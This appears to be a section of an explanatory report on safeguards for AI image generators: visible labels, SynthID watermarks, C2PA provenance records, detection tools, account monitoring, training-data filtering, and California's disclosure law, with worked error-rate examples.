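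Jacob Shapiro, who co-wrote the 2024 audit, told Princeton SPIA that companies might not disclose their moderation policies and "have no obligation to do so". He recommends continuous public-interest audits of the most widely used systems. The weekly test shows that much of this work can be automated, but it used programming interfaces, which are easier to automate than the apps most people use. Auditors would need to run at least a sample of the same prompts through the apps on the same days. Otherwise they could test a developer's filter for years and miss a change that affects millions of app users.

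## Safeguards that do not depend on a topic list

A filter has to block or allow a picture before anyone has written its caption. Some safeguards avoid that decision by making the picture less convincing, or by recording where it came from so that someone can assess it later. Others change what the model learns, or monitor all of an account's activity instead of a single prompt.

### Limits on realism

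A service can answer a sensitive request with an illustration instead of refusing it. For example, the language model that rewrites prompts could specify an illustrated style, and an image filter could check that the result doesn't look like a photograph.

A drawing is poor evidence whatever caption someone adds, and a screenshot or a cropped copy is no more convincing than the original.

In the earlier example of 10,000 monthly requests for images of ballot boxes in transit, refusing every request would fail 9,950 honest users. If seven in ten of those users could use a drawing instead, answering every request with a drawing would fail only 2,985 of them.

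The best evidence that producing cartoons instead of realistic images works on a large service is ChatGPT's October 2026 switch to cartoons for election fraud, although that limit still depends on a topic. A service that made every image a cartoon wouldn't need to know the topic, but it would lose customers who want realistic pictures of products or rooms.

Limiting a generator to illustrations also can't prevent harms that don't depend on realism. A cartoon poster with the wrong election date misleads voters as effectively as a photograph would, and a degrading drawing of a classmate can still humiliate her.

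### Visible labels

An image generator can put a visible label, such as the words "AI-generated" in a corner, on an image whatever its topic, so the label also covers fabrications that no company has thought to list. Viewers can read it without special software.

Anyone can crop a visible mark out of the corner of an image, and image-editing software can fill in the area behind one. *SynthID-Image* (Gowal, Bunel and colleagues, 2025) treats visible marks as ineffective for this reason.

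Even an intact label doesn't always help. NewsGuard asked three chatbots whether AI-generated videos were real. All three did much better when the videos had visible marks, but ChatGPT still failed 7.5% of those tests and Grok 30%. Grok mistook the mark of OpenAI's video app Sora for the name of a nonexistent broadcaster, "Sora News".

### Hidden marks

SynthID, Google DeepMind's system, hides a mark in the picture itself. It works in three steps:

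1. The image model finishes the picture.
2. A neural network called an encoder changes the pixels by amounts too small to notice.
3. Later, a second network called a decoder examines a copy of the picture and gives it a score. If the score is above a threshold, the decoder reports a mark.

Google trains the two networks together. In simplified form, training minimises the average of

error(D(T(E(x))), marked) + error(D(T(x)), unmarked), with d(x, E(x)) ≤ ε,

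where x is a picture, E is the encoder, D is the decoder and T is a random everyday change such as cropping or compression. The first term penalises missed marks, and the second penalises false alarms. The condition limits the visible difference d between the original and the marked picture to a small amount ε. Because training includes the everyday changes, the decoder learns to find marks in altered copies.

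A larger ε would make the mark easier to find but also easier to see. Storing more information in the mark, such as which model made the picture, makes it harder to keep the mark both detectable and invisible. During development, the SynthID team compared marked and unmarked pictures side by side. They wanted the mark to be subtle enough that they would guess correctly which picture was marked only 40% to 60% of the time, close to chance.

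Gowal and colleagues report that their method detected marks more reliably after everyday changes than the other methods they tested. They write that perfect security against deliberate attacks is impossible and that they tried to make the main attacks difficult and expensive. The EBU, the association of European public broadcasters, warns in a guide for journalists that tools claiming to remove SynthID marks already exist.

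False alarms matter because platforms may check enormous numbers of pictures. Gowal and colleagues compared watermarking methods at a false alarm rate of 0.1%. At that rate, a platform that scanned a billion pictures without watermarks would wrongly report watermarks in a million of them. It would therefore need a stricter threshold, which would also miss more real watermarks.

SynthID used to identify only pictures from Google. Indicator, a publication about online deception, reported that OpenAI added SynthID to its own generators in May 2026. The fake front pages that NewsGuard got from ChatGPT in December should therefore have hidden marks, which stay with the picture, unlike ChatGPT's written warning.

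Google has marked more than 100 billion images and videos, and people have used the Gemini app's checking feature 50 million times, according to SecurityBrief. That is one check for every 2,000 marked items, so most of the benefit will have to come from platforms that check automatically.

A working watermark also doesn't help if the tool that checks for it gives the wrong result. Lead Stories (2026), a fact-checking organisation, found that when someone uploaded several files in one chat, Gemini repeated the first file's SynthID result for all the others. Google said in July that it had fixed the fault.

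### Signed records of origin

The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group, publishes a standard for attaching a record of origin to a file. The generator's software computes a short fingerprint of the picture, stores it in a record with details such as the tool's name, and signs the record with a secret key. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. If someone later changes the picture or the record, the check fails.

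A signed record can hold far more information than a hidden mark can, including a history of edits, and it is much harder to forge. It can also help show that a photograph is genuine, since some phones and cameras sign photographs when they take them. But the record is metadata, stored alongside the picture instead of in it. A screenshot doesn't copy it, and many websites delete it by accident when they process an upload.

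The two methods therefore complement each other. The record gives a picture's full history, but if it is lost, the hidden mark may still show which company's generator made the picture. OpenAI now uses both, and Gemini can check for both.

Neither method shows whether a picture is deceptive. An AI mark on a photograph may mean that someone used AI to invent the whole scene or only to remove a lamp post. *SB 1000* (2026), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of a bill on such marks, also warns that people can add an AI mark to a genuine photograph to make it look fake.

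### Detection tools

Developers train detection tools on large collections of AI-generated and genuine pictures to recognize traces that image models leave unintentionally. Unlike a hidden mark, detection doesn't require the generator to add anything to the picture, so it is the only method here that can identify pictures made with a downloaded model by someone who wants to conceal their origin.

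People can't reliably recognise AI-generated images by eye. Das reports in *People spot AI-generated images from recent models 54% of the time* that American adults recognised about 71% of pictures from early Midjourney models but only 54% of those from models released since 2025, close to the roughly 50% expected from guessing.

AI-image detectors do better, but they are not reliable. The Star's *These tools say they can spot AI fakes. Do they really work?* (2026) describes a New York Times test in which many detectors quickly recognised a simple fake but had more trouble with complex images. ChatGPT didn't recognise a fake it had made moments earlier.

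Mistakes about genuine pictures can do as much harm as mistakes about fakes, because they discredit real evidence and the people who post it. NewsGuard (2026) ran 15 authentic photographs from the US–Iran war through five detectors. ScamAI labelled six as AI-generated, ZeroGPT labelled three, and AI or Not labelled one. Hive and Sightengine made no mistakes, but with only 15 photographs, their true error rates could be as high as 18%. The test included no fakes, so a tool that labelled every picture genuine would also have had a perfect score.

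### California's disclosure law

The California AI Transparency Act requires companies to disclose where pictures, video and audio came from, but doesn't ban any subject. It took effect on 2 August 2026, and the state amended it on 30 September through SB 1000.

The text published by CalMatters (2026) gives anyone who produces a generative AI system that is publicly accessible in California two main duties:

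- **A hidden disclosure.** The provider must include, as far as is technically feasible, its own name, the system's name and version, the date and time, a unique identifier, and whether the system created or altered the content. The disclosure has to be "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove". Minor changes such as cropping or colour correction don't require one.
- **A free verification tool.** Users must be able to upload a file or give a link and find out whether that provider's system made or altered the content.

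The original act covered only systems with more than a million monthly users. SB 1000 removed that threshold and the duty to offer users a visible label, as Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026) explains. One advocacy group objected to dropping the label requirement, arguing that visible labels are the easiest way for the public to learn where a picture came from.

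The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 853* (2025) adds more duties from 1 January 2027. Social networks, search engines and similar platforms with more than two million monthly users will have to detect standard records of origin, show users what those records contain and avoid knowingly removing them. Websites that offer AI models for download must not knowingly offer models that don't add the disclosures. The bill set a penalty of $5,000 per violation, and each day counts separately for providers and platforms.

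Early compliance was poor. In August 2026, Indicator and the human rights organisation WITNESS looked for verification tools from 13 companies. Seven didn't appear to have a dedicated public tool. Of the other six, only one had a tool that identified every test image from its own generator.

Even if every provider complied fully, someone with a picture of unknown origin might have to try dozens of tools, because each tool is only required to recognise its own provider's content. The law allows providers to share one tool instead, which would be much more useful.

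### Chatbots after the law took effect

Many people will ask a chatbot whether a picture is real. Brennan Center researchers showed chatbots the fakes that AI tools had made for their study earlier in 2026. According to Ahmed, most of the chatbots misjudged the pictures, even ones they had generated themselves.

The Brennan Center tested chatbots again after California's law requiring digital labels in AI-generated images took effect. Ahmed (2026) reported on 5 October, in *Chatbots Still Bad at Spotting AI-Generated Images Despite New Law*, that the chatbots still failed to recognise these images. Most did not check for the labels.

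This doesn't show that the labels were missing or that the companies broke the law. The law requires a verification tool but doesn't require a chat model to use it when someone asks about a picture. A chatbot that judges only by appearance is guessing just as a person would, but it answers more confidently. Connecting chatbots to the existing checks would be a fairly small change, and Google has already done it. *How we're bringing AI image verification to the Gemini app* (Kohli and Richardson, 2025) announced SynthID checks on the day Nano Banana Pro came out.

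Chatbots can also keep getting a fake wrong after journalists have exposed it. Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, asked several chatbots about fake content and false claims, and got misinformation both before and after it published articles about those fakes and claims.

### Monitoring accounts

Some misuse is visible only across many requests. One portrait of a reporter is harmless, but a user who makes portraits, biographies and articles for seven reporters who don't exist may be running a fake news operation. Companies look for such patterns in what users request, how often they request it, and which other accounts are involved. If the evidence is strong enough, they close the accounts.

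Acting against users who misuse a generator can enforce rules about purpose and quantity, which a filter can't apply to a single prompt. In October 2026, OpenAI reported stopping Iranian operatives who had used ChatGPT to write almost 100 false news stories under the names of seven invented reporters. That case involved text, but the same method can work for images.

Combining several warning signs makes monitoring more accurate, but it also misses more deceptive accounts. Suppose one account in 10,000 belongs to a deceptive campaign, and each of three warning signs appears independently in 60% of campaign accounts and 0.5% of others.

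| Signs that must all be present | Flagged accounts that belong to a campaign | Campaign accounts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| One | 1% | 60% |
| Two | 59% | 36% |
| Three | 99% | 22% |

If the company flags every account that shows at least one sign, nearly all the flagged accounts are innocent. If it requires three signs, nearly all the flagged accounts belong to the campaign, but it misses about four in five campaign accounts. The true results would be worse, because real signs also tend to occur together in innocent accounts, such as those of a busy newsroom.

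Monitoring usually works too late for the first victims. Legitimate outlets had already published some of the Iranian operation's stories when OpenAI stopped it. Monitoring also can't catch someone who needs only one picture, because a single request doesn't form a pattern. And it requires the company to keep and examine records of its users' activity, though most of them have done nothing wrong. OpenAI's report gives a count of stories, but readers can't tell from it how many similar operations the company missed.

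### Removing a subject from the training data

Leaving pictures of a subject out of the training data protects less than it seems to, even though users of a downloadable model can't simply delete this safeguard as they can a filter. In *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation*, Creţu, Kireev and colleagues (2025) studied the removal of pictures of children from training data. They concluded that current methods give limited protection when the company keeps control of the model and none when people can download it. The removal also made the models worse at drawing harmless subjects related to children.

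The method still depends on a list, because the developer has to choose what to remove. It therefore works poorly against fabricated images. A model trained without images of ballot boxes would be useless for illustrating a poll worker's training guide, but it could still produce a convincing fake image of a queue outside a failing bank.

### How the options compare

| Safeguard | When it acts | Must it know the topic? | Does it survive copying and cropping? | Does it work for downloadable models? |
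|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training-data filtering | Before generation | Yes | Not applicable | No lasting protection |
| Illustration instead of realism | During generation | Yes, unless the service illustrates everything | Yes | No |
| Visible label | After generation | No | Copying yes, cropping often not | Only if the user leaves it on |
| Hidden mark (SynthID) | After generation | No | Usually | Only if the user leaves it on |
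| Signed record (C2PA) | After generation | No | Often lost | Only if the user leaves it on |
| Detection tool | After generation | No | Partly | Yes, with errors |
| Account monitoring | Mostly after generation | No, but it needs signs of misuse | Not applicable | No |

The methods that need no list mostly act after the picture exists. The exceptions are costly, like a service that never makes realistic pictures.

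### If a label doesn't prevent the picture

Critics object that a label doesn't stop anyone from making a fabrication, or from believing it. A label helps viewers only if the generator added a mark, the mark survived and the platform displayed it:

share of AI pictures labelled = share marked × share of marks that survive × share of those that platforms display.

If these shares were 80%, 90% and 50%, viewers would see labels on 36% of AI pictures. Making the marks indestructible would raise this only to 40%, while getting platforms to display every mark they receive would raise it to 72%. Platforms do seem to be weak at displaying labels. A separate audit by Indicator found that they were failing to label AI content, and Meta, Pinterest and TikTok didn't dispute its findings.

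Partial labelling can also make unlabelled fakes more believable. Senator Becker, who wrote the California bill, warned that visible labels imply that unlabelled pictures are authentic. If 10% of the pictures on a platform are AI-generated and 36% of those are labelled, about 6.6% of the unlabelled pictures are still AI-generated, so a missing label is only weak evidence that a picture is real.

Supporters of marking reply that it lets platforms and journalists respond to how an image is used, which no filter could judge in advance. Suppose someone posts a picture of ballots in a bin as a photograph of last night's count. If the picture carries a mark showing that an AI model made it, the mark contradicts the claim, and the platform can add a warning or limit the post's spread. The platform can still leave the same picture alone on a film-maker's page.

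Journalists can use watermarks in the same way. In January 2026 the White House posted a photograph of a woman crying, but an earlier version showed her not crying. The Intercept (2026) uploaded both versions to Gemini, along with a cropped and re-encoded copy of the White House's picture, and asked about SynthID watermarks. Comparing the two versions was enough to show that someone had altered the picture, but a watermark could also show whose AI tool had made the change.

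The reply is convincing for pictures that harm by deceiving people, provided the platform acts before many people have seen them. It doesn't work for sexualised pictures of real people, which can hurt the person shown even when every viewer knows they are fake. The company has to stop the generator from making those.
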